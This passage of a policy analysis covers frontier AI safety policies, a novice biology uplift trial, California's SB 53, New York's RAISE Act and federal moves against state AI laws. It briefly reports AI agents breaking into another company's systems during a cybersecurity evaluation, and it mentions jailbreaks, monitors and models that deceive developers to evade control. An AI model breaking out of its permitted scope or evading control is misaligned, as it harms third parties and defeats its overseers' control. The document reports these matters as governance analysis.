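The main defense is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read what the user and Claude write and interrupt when the exchange enters a narrow range of biological weapons information. Anthropic trained them on artificial conversations it had generated about prohibited uses, permissible uses close to a threat, and clearly permissible uses. Slower monitors review conversations afterwards. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found universal jailbreaks, planned to repair its defenses within days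 or weeks of a discovery, and gave vetted customers exemptions for legitimate science. To protect Claude's weights, it limited how fast data could leave its systems and introduced controls that require two people's approval.

Anthropic kept its word here, even though the classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. But the company itself set the threshold, arranged the tests and judged its defenses sufficient. It understandably kept its detailed attack scenarios secret, since they might help an attacker. Outsiders found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it knew how to fix. The company also kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model did not need stronger protections.

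Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. According to its log of policy versions, version 2.2, dated May 14, the same month as the release, widened the group of company insiders whose theft attempts the security rules don't have to withstand. The change may have been sensible, because defending against skilled insiders is very hard, but a regulated company would have needed outside approval first.

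OpenAI soon faced the same uncertainty with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. In its safety report, *ChatGPT agent*, the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the model as High and turned on the matching safeguards.

### How much mid-2025 models helped novices

Both companies relied largely on written tests and expert opinion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined what beginners could do with a model's help by putting 153 people with little laboratory experience in a real laboratory. The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

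The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use ordinary internet resources and 77 to use the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers so that refusals would not hide the information the models could provide. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in for a dangerous one. They received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to work out the method, choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and operate the equipment without instruction.

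The main measure was how many people completed three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), but the difference could be due to chance. Participants with AI also got further through the work, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

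There were only nine full successes in total, so the main comparison could have missed a sizable effect. The researchers therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them, but a tenfold increase is very unlikely.

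The participants' conversations suggest that the benefit was small because the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, and a beginner had little chance of noticing. The models' step-by-step instructions for growing cells were usable. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial fits Anthropic's threshold fairly well, because about four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates and a similar share came from scientific or technical fields. In hindsight, the danger from models of Claude Opus 4's generation looks modest, at least for people like these working alone for eight weeks. Anthropic's caution still seems right. It had no such data in May 2025, and it had never said how much help counts as "significantly" assisting someone, so even a 1.4-fold improvement could fall above or below its threshold. The result may not hold for a skilled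 group, a longer project or a 2026 model.

### Changes to the policies in 2026

At least four of the five companies later revised or replaced their policies.

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy was the most contested. Older versions had committed the company to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, call the version of February 24, 2026 the policy's most significant update yet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on its own judgment that benefits exceed risks, though he preferred that it drop the old promise openly rather than quietly break it later.

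Anthropic (2026) said that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. That claim has some merit, because by July version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provided for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. Outsiders could read and check more, but Anthropic gave up much of the promise that would have forced it to stop.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, tightened its policy. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, added a lower threshold for models that could contribute to chemical or biological attacks with significant but not severe harm. It also raised the security recommended for dangerous models, adding defenses against insiders and well-funded criminals. Meta later published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers loss of control as well as cyber, chemical and biological risks. xAI replaced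 its policy with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) on December 31, 2025, the day before a California law requiring such documents took effect, and issued another version on June 30 (xAI, 2026).

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Its 2025 policy called for OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead tightened security, monitored the model's reasoning for dangerous actions, and paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet the new controls.

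OpenAI can defend this under the wording of its policy, which promised a halt only for a model that had crossed the threshold, while Anthropic's 2025 rule applied even if a model only might have crossed it. OpenAI could also argue that the new controls were the safeguards it had promised to specify. But it did not describe them as meeting a Critical standard, and nobody outside the company had the power to decide whether they did. OpenAI did disclose the problem within a day of reaching its conclusion, which is more than its policy required for an unreleased model.

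### Evidence on compliance

The best numbers on whether companies keep voluntary promises concern the 2023 White House commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find faults. They gave a company a point for each yes supported by its own public documents up to the end of 2024.

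The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of security practices for weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points, and the other eleven companies scored zero. Weak protection matters for biological and cyber risk because someone who steals the weights can use the model without any of the commercial product's filters.

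These scores are better evidence of what companies disclosed than of what they did. A company with excellent security that it kept secret would score zero, and secrecy is easiest to justify for security. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some low scorers also do little model development and had few model weights to protect. Companies could also earn points for things they would have done anyway, so a high score does not show that the pledge changed a company's behavior. The study ends before 2025 and leaves out xAI, which never signed the 2023 commitments.

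Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what counts as fulfillment and require companies to report their progress, for instance after six months. The Accord of September 2026 was the first joint federal pledge to include outside auditors.

Late and missing safety reports are easier to judge because anyone can check whether a document exists. xAI published a *Draft Risk Management Framework* (2025) in February but did not publish the finished policy until August 20. The newsletter AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, noted that xAI had "finally published" the policy along with its first model card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests. The public had been using xAI's Grok models since 2023. According to the newsletter, the policy would do very little to reduce risk. One of the policy's limits allowed xAI to deploy a model that lied in almost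 half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. xAI had not replied to the criticism.

Two larger developers did give reasons for missing or late safety documentation. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later, saying the first release had been experimental. Neither reason is absurd, but both depend on how the company classifies its own releases. OpenAI, for example, decides which releases count as the "major deployments" for which it promised to publish results.

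### When a broken promise becomes deception

A voluntary promise can gain some legal force once a company uses it to reassure customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws that their attorneys general enforce. Broadly, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

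Privacy promises became enforceable in this way. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking voluntary promises to users about their data, and Facebook settled by accepting a binding order. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to resolve charges that it had violated that order.

The same reasoning could apply to a developer that tells customers it tests every new model for biological risk and then skips the tests. A state would have to show that the company made the claim, that it was false or misleading, and that it mattered to customers. Each of these would be hard to prove from a company's safety policy. Such policies often use phrases like "we may" and "where appropriate", and xAI warned that it might change its approach. Few customers choose a chatbot because of its maker's threshold for biological weapons risk. A state would have a stronger case against a plain advertising claim that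 a product is safe.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims of that broader kind in October 2026. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT's Safety* (Nagle, 2026) describes coordinated suits alleging that the company concealed ChatGPT's risks to public safety. If the states win, developers will have reason to be more careful about what they tell the public, but they will not be required to test models for cyber, biological or chemical risks. They could also reduce their legal risk by promising less, except where a state law requires them to publish a safety policy.

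## The failed moratorium and the new state laws of 2025

California and New York enacted laws in 2025 that require large AI developers to publish a safety policy. For part of that year, it was unclear whether states could enforce such laws, because in May the House of Representatives voted to suspend state AI regulation for ten years.

### The ten-year ban in the budget bill

House Republicans put the ban, usually known as the moratorium, into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill that carried much of Trump's domestic agenda. The clause sat in a section about modernizing the Commerce Department's computer systems, as the campaign document *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* shows. It would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems in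 interstate commerce, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Congress would have preempted the state rules without writing federal rules to replace them.

The House moratorium exempted state laws that imposed criminal penalties, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. A state could still have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, but it could not have fined a developer for failing to publish a safety policy, because that is a civil duty aimed specifically at AI.

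The bill passed the House on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican whose vote could have changed the result, later admitted that she had not known about the moratorium when she voted for the bill and would otherwise have voted against it.

Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority but allows senators to challenge provisions that have little to do with the budget. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio supported federal control of AI rules but told Fortune (2025) that he was unsure the ban could survive Senate procedure. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee then tied the moratorium to federal money for building internet infrastructure, as Duffy reported in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*. This connected the ban to the budget, but it also gave senators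 from rural states a new reason to dislike it.

Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the committee, tried to save the measure by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Their compromise would have shortened the ban to five years for states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal AI infrastructure funding, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. PBS reported that it exempted some kinds of state law unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could therefore have challenged even an exempted child-safety law by arguing that it was too burdensome.

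Blackburn backed out and joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, in proposing to delete the whole provision. Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, described their amendment as the sign that the compromise had failed. Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the provision (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*; Bill Sponsor, *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*, 2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium on July 4.

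Fewer senators objected to preemption than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to delete the provision after his deal collapsed, and others who liked the idea had little reason to vote to keep a provision that was bound to fail. Cantwell said the vote would allow Congress to work on a national AI framework.

### The opposition in both parties

Some Republican senators thought their own states had valuable AI laws and did not want to put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios (2025). Republican critics also raised concerns about deepfakes, lost jobs and states' rights, The Markup (2025) reported. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in a letter opposing the ban, according to WPLN, a Nashville public radio station. More than 260 state lawmakers sent their own letter.

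Democrats put more weight on consumer protection. Cantwell mentioned state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. A Senate Commerce Committee document warned that states would not be able to enforce privacy laws, or rules against predatory lending when a lender used AI. The lending example may have overstated the effect, given the exception for general laws, but a lender facing a fine would have argued in court that the exception didn't apply.

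AI safety advocates also opposed the moratorium, but most of the objections were about children, artists, consumers and grants, and hardly any were about biological weapons or automated hacking. Laws on frontier models survived mainly because the moratorium would also have blocked many laws that were more popular.

Microsoft, Meta and White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks were on the other side, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

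### The second attempt, through the defense bill

In November Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried again through the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as a bill it has to pass. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) described the effort as a response to emerging regulation in New York and California. A defense bill does not have to meet the budget rules that had complicated the first attempt, but it normally needs 60 Senate votes, so Republicans could not pass it alone.

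Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors opposed the plan, according to Neenan (2025), a reporter for the trade publication Broadband Breakfast. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, MacKenzie also credited parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers for its defeat. On December 2 Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, though he was still looking for another. According to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, this loss might hurt the industry more than the first. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws on December 11.

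### Whom the two state laws cover

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, had to make major concessions to pass SB 53. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million.

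New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature rewrite it. She complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced nearly all of the act's text with language modeled on California's law.

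The rewrite weakened the act in at least two ways. It lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 1422 — Violations* (2026), and $30 million for later ones. It also removed a ban on large developers releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been the only rule in either state to keep a dangerous model off the market.

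Both laws now define catastrophic risk in the same words. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
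- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Falling share prices do not count as property damage, and information already public elsewhere in much the same form does not count as a model's contribution.

The second item may not cover an attack on a hospital in which a criminal directs the model step by step, however much damage it does, because the criminal is exercising a kind of oversight. The cyber thresholds in OpenAI's and Meta's policies have no such limit. But the states are stricter than some companies about the scale of harm. OpenAI's 2025 policy was written for disasters with thousands of victims, while the statutory definition covers those with as few as 51.

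The main duties below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Date of effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
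| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | The same |
| Safety policy (large developers) | Publish it, follow it and review it every year; publish and justify any material change within 30 days | The same, with methods described "in detail" |
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers: basic facts, such as intended uses. Large developers: also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The same |
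| Risks from a developer's internal use (large developers) | Summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours of concluding, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred; the same 24-hour rule |
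| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek that penalty | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

The computing threshold is the one in Biden's Executive Order 14110, and it covers both the original training and later fine-tuning. Neither state copied Biden's much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. A specialized model for designing viruses could therefore fall outside both laws because it is too small or not general-purpose.

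These penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue must still publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but if it doesn't, the attorney general cannot fine it under either penalty clause. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

### Old promises and new duties

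California's legislators openly based the central requirement of SB 53, the publication of safety policies, on what companies were already doing. They noted in the bill's findings that major developers had "already voluntarily established" this as an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. New York's legislators adopted almost the same finding. The companies' pledges made legislation easier by giving legislators an existing practice to require.

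Publishing a safety policy and issuing a report with each new model were existing practices, and a company can meet the reporting duty with the model card it would have written anyway. The ten topics a policy must cover are also familiar, and include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of unreleased model weights, use of outside evaluators and handling of incidents.

The duty to follow the policy is new. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety policy risked embarrassment and perhaps a difficult lawsuit over deception. In California, it now risks a civil penalty for the breach itself. A large developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although both states excuse statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

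Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are also new legal duties. The summaries matter because a model can cause harm before it goes on sale, and the 2023 White House testing pledge covered only major public releases. California also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. New York's act has no equivalent provisions, but it requires large developers to file an ownership statement, renew it every two years and share the cost of running the state office.

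Neither state decided how safe a model has to be. A developer still chooses its own thresholds, runs its own tests and can weaken its policy, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Anthropic revised its security standard in the month it released Claude Opus 4, and SB 53 would probably have allowed this. Requiring developers to follow their own policies may encourage vaguer ones, because a company cannot easily break a loosely worded promise.

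Enforcement is another weak point. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The criticism seems fair, because SB 53 gives the state no inspectors and no right to test a model. New York may do better, because its office can write rules and add reporting requirements without new legislation. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that New York's attorney general had set up a dedicated enforcement team.

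SB 53's first visible failure came from its definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it is on the catastrophic scale. The definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, which fit none of these categories. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the break-in and that Wiener considered this a mistake.

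### How a federal standard can replace a state report

SB 53 lets developers meet a federal standard instead of California's, but only for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose. The document must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. Once a developer tells the office that it intends to comply by meeting the federal standard, California treats it as complying with the state's incident rules to the extent that it meets that standard.

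Suppose that CAISI published voluntary guidance asking developers to report serious incidents to it within ten days. If California designated that guidance and a developer opted in, the developer could report to CAISI instead of California. But missing the ten-day deadline would then violate California law, and a large developer could be fined up to $1 million.

The developer would still have to publish its safety policy and model reports and submit summaries of internal risk. It could withdraw its declaration and return to the state procedure. If the federal government weakened the guidance so that it was no longer equivalent, the Office of Emergency Services would have to revoke the designation. A company's own pledge could not qualify, because it is not a federal law, regulation or guidance document.

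The New York State Senate text has nearly the same mechanism, but it also requires a developer that reports under a federal standard to send New York a copy at the same time. Without this requirement, California might not learn of an incident if the federal agency did not pass the report on.

### The arguments over state-by-state rules

The first argument for state action is that Congress had passed no general AI safety law and had no replacement for state laws ready when the House voted for the moratorium. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom made this argument when he signed the bill, citing the "absence of a comprehensive federal framework". The federal duty for developers to report their test results had also ended in January 2025. SB 53 restored some of that reporting and made much of it public.

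Congress can also learn from state laws what works. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence in the meantime, and note that New York and Illinois have followed it. This is a good argument for a disclosure law but a weaker one for stricter rules, such as the mandatory standards and emergency shutdown power that Newsom's administration proposed (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). By the time of that proposal, however, the July break-in had provided some of the missing evidence.

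Opponents of state AI laws worry first about cost. Moreno told Fortune that "you can't have a patchwork of 50 states" because AI does not stop at state borders. A company that sells one model in every state might have to meet the strictest rule on every point or pay lawyers to reconcile conflicting rules. State lawmakers had filed hundreds of AI bills by June 2025, on subjects from elections to education (Tuquero, 2025).

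The patchwork of state frontier safety laws was still small. Hochul's amendments made New York's law so similar to California's that a developer could publish one policy for both and meet both incident-reporting deadlines by following the shorter one. The duties also fall mainly on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The cost argument is much stronger against other state AI laws, such as Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, which reach many more businesses. It could become stronger for frontier models too if New York's office adds requirements by rule while California's legislature takes a different approach.

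National security is the more serious objection. Biological weapons and foreign hackers are federal concerns, and the federal government has the weapons specialists and classified intelligence needed to assess them. In California, incident reports go to an agency better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. New York's office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Each additional office that holds sensitive reports is also another target for spies. Because developers rarely write a separate safety policy for each state, California's legislators also in effect decide what companies must disclose to people in Ohio, who cannot vote them out.

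Both states limited this problem by asking for little that requires such expertise. Companies do the testing and may redact published documents to protect national security, and state officials can pass incident reports to the federal government. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The objection would be stronger against a state that tried to judge for itself whether a model could help build a weapon, or that ordered a developer to shut a model down. It also supports passing a federal law with duties of its own, which the moratorium did not contain.

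## The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws by the time Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. He lacked the power to suspend those laws himself, but he could tell federal agencies to sue the states, withhold grants from them and look for existing federal powers that might override the state laws.

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) opens with Trump's reasons for the order. He complained that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states regulate business outside their own borders. He also accused states of requiring companies to "embed ideological bias within models". His only example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force a model to give false answers to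 avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, attacked the same law in Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*. He objected that Colorado had made it illegal for an AI model to have a "disparate impact", meaning a worse outcome for one group even when the tool applies the same criteria to everyone.

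Trump wanted Congress to replace the state rules with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Until it did, federal agencies were to act against the state laws he considered most excessive.

### What each agency had to do

| Section | Who had to act | Task | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Create the AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9 |
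| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Probably missed the deadline; later status unclear |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Deny BEAD non-deployment funds to states with listed laws, as far as federal law allows | March 11, 2026 | Unclear |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Decide whether they can tie other discretionary grants to a state's AI laws | None | Unclear |
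| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start considering a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Unclear |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that make models alter truthful outputs | March 11, 2026 | Draft released on July 1 |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Recommend a law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws | None | Proposal released in March |

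Commerce had to list at least two kinds of state law. The first requires models to "alter their truthful outputs", which was Trump's complaint about Colorado. The second may force developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act consist largely of disclosure duties, so Commerce could have listed them as the second kind without finding that they affected models' answers.

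The order barred the advisers from recommending that Congress preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, a state's own purchase and use of AI, or computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and it left room for further exceptions. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported in March that the resulting proposal would stop states from enforcing safety and discrimination restrictions.

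Bullock (2025), of the legal research institute LawAI, pointed out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the exceptions limit only the recommendation. The Justice Department could still sue a state over a child safety law, and an agency could still withhold a grant because of one. Some conservative commentators thought officials would never do this. Bullock replied that "child safety" is a loose category, and that states could rewrite many of the laws the White House dislikes so that they qualify.

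These instructions did not change any company's duties under state law, because an executive order cannot displace state law by itself. Trump did not claim that this one did, and SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later. To override a state law, the administration still needed a court ruling, an agency with the power to preempt it, or an act of Congress. But it could threaten states with lawsuits or the loss of grants without any of these.

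### The draft that attacked SB 53

A draft of the order had leaked in November. Bullock calls the final version "virtually identical" in substance, but the White House had removed an attack on California. The draft named California's SB 53 beside the Colorado law, and its drafters dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. They also blamed these laws on people pursuing a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning the use of public fear to obtain rules that would serve their own interests.

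The signed order mentions neither SB 53 nor catastrophic risk. The White House may have dropped the draft's language because it contradicted the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which took such risks seriously. Bullock thought the change made action against SB 53 "merely probable" instead of "virtually certain".

The White House also added the references to child safety and gave Sacks a consulting role in the review of discretionary grants. Bullock doubted that one busy adviser could check every agency's answer, though he thought the change might make agencies slightly more willing to withhold money.

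Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) still predicted in March that the administration would probably target California's and New York's frontier safety laws first. Republican state lawmakers were uneasy too, and 50 of them had signed a letter about the issue. One signatory, Thad Claggett, who was working on his own AI bill, told Axios that "we are very interested in protecting our people". The White House did not directly answer Axios' questions about the letter.

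### The case that state AI laws burden interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred that this power also limits the states, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject, a doctrine known as the dormant commerce clause. Trump named it among the grounds for the task force's lawsuits. It suits the administration because there is no federal AI statute to enforce.

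Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, had made this argument in September 2025. According to Bullock, its supporters rely mainly on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case. Under *Pike*, a state law that treats local and outside businesses alike can still be unconstitutional if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

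A developer usually sells the same model across the country, so a rule written in New York can change how a company in California serves all its customers. Andreessen Horowitz argued that this burden was excessive because laws such as the RAISE Act were unlikely to provide the safety benefits their sponsors promised.

Bullock thinks this argument would probably fail because of a more recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Pork producers had challenged a California law against selling meat from pigs kept in very small spaces. Most of the affected farms were in other states, but the Supreme Court ruled for California. Bullock reads the case mainly as showing that a state law generally survives a commerce clause challenge unless it deliberately favors local businesses over outsiders. Supporters of the commerce clause argument usually concede that the state AI laws they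 dislike do not favor local businesses in this way.

This reading is slightly too favorable to the states, because six of the nine justices in *Ross* left room for *Pike* challenges to laws that do not discriminate. A judge might still have to weigh a state AI law's burdens against its benefits. But the justices refused to treat a state law as almost automatically invalid just because it affects business elsewhere, which badly weakens Trump's complaint that states regulate beyond their borders.

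The states would have a good case even if a judge did weigh burdens and benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had required a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes inside the state to protect the reputation of the state's growers. The Court noted that this was not a safety regulation, a type of local rule it had long accepted. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are safety laws, and much of what they require is paperwork that the largest developers were already producing. Bullock argues that whether this paperwork makes New Yorkers safer is a policy judgment, which courts usually leave to legislators.

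A state law would be much easier to challenge if it exempted the state's own AI companies from a costly rule. Two states' laws might also be easier to challenge if they differed so much that a developer had to build a separate model for each, but California and New York had written nearly the same law.

Trump's other stated ground was that "existing Federal regulations" preempt state AI laws. There were few such regulations to cite, and Trump had made this argument harder in January 2025 by revoking the Biden order behind a proposed Commerce Department rule. That rule would have required quarterly reports from frontier developers, which would have overlapped with the summaries of internal risk that SB 53 requires. Had it been finished, it might have supported a claim that the state reports conflicted with federal regulation. Bullock adds that companies can bring preemption suits themselves,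 and that he knew of none against the best-known state AI laws when he wrote.

A First Amendment challenge may be a bigger threat to SB 53 than either of these arguments. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled material such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought the state was probably compelling the companies to express opinions on disputed subjects. A developer could make the same argument about having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. California would answer that it wants facts about how a company tests its product, which is a stronger position than it had in the social media case.

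### Colorado and Minnesota

The Attorney General created the task force one day before the deadline. The Justice Department's memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), mostly repeats the order and does not name a state law to challenge. The Attorney General or a designee leads the group, which includes lawyers from the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division.

Three months later the department challenged a state AI law for the first time, joining a lawsuit xAI had already filed against Colorado's SB 24-205. The law, passed in 2024, covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It required the companies that build and use these systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Businesses using them also had to assess the risks and notify the people affected. The law had little to do with the cyber, biological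 and chemical risks that worried federal safety testers.

xAI sued on April 9, 2026, a little under three months before the law was due to take effect. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), a law firm's note, the company relied on free speech, the dormant commerce clause, due process and equal protection. It argued that Colorado would make developers rebuild their models to express views the state preferred.

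The Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit on April 24 with a narrower argument. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) relied only on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex. It objected that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, apparently because a company may have to take race or sex into account to close a statistical gap between groups. It also objected that Colorado exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination".

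The department could use the equal protection argument because Trump had allowed suits on any ground the Attorney General considered valid. But that argument is almost useless against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since neither law requires developers to consider anyone's race or sex. A victory in Colorado would therefore not have given the administration a way to overturn the frontier safety laws.

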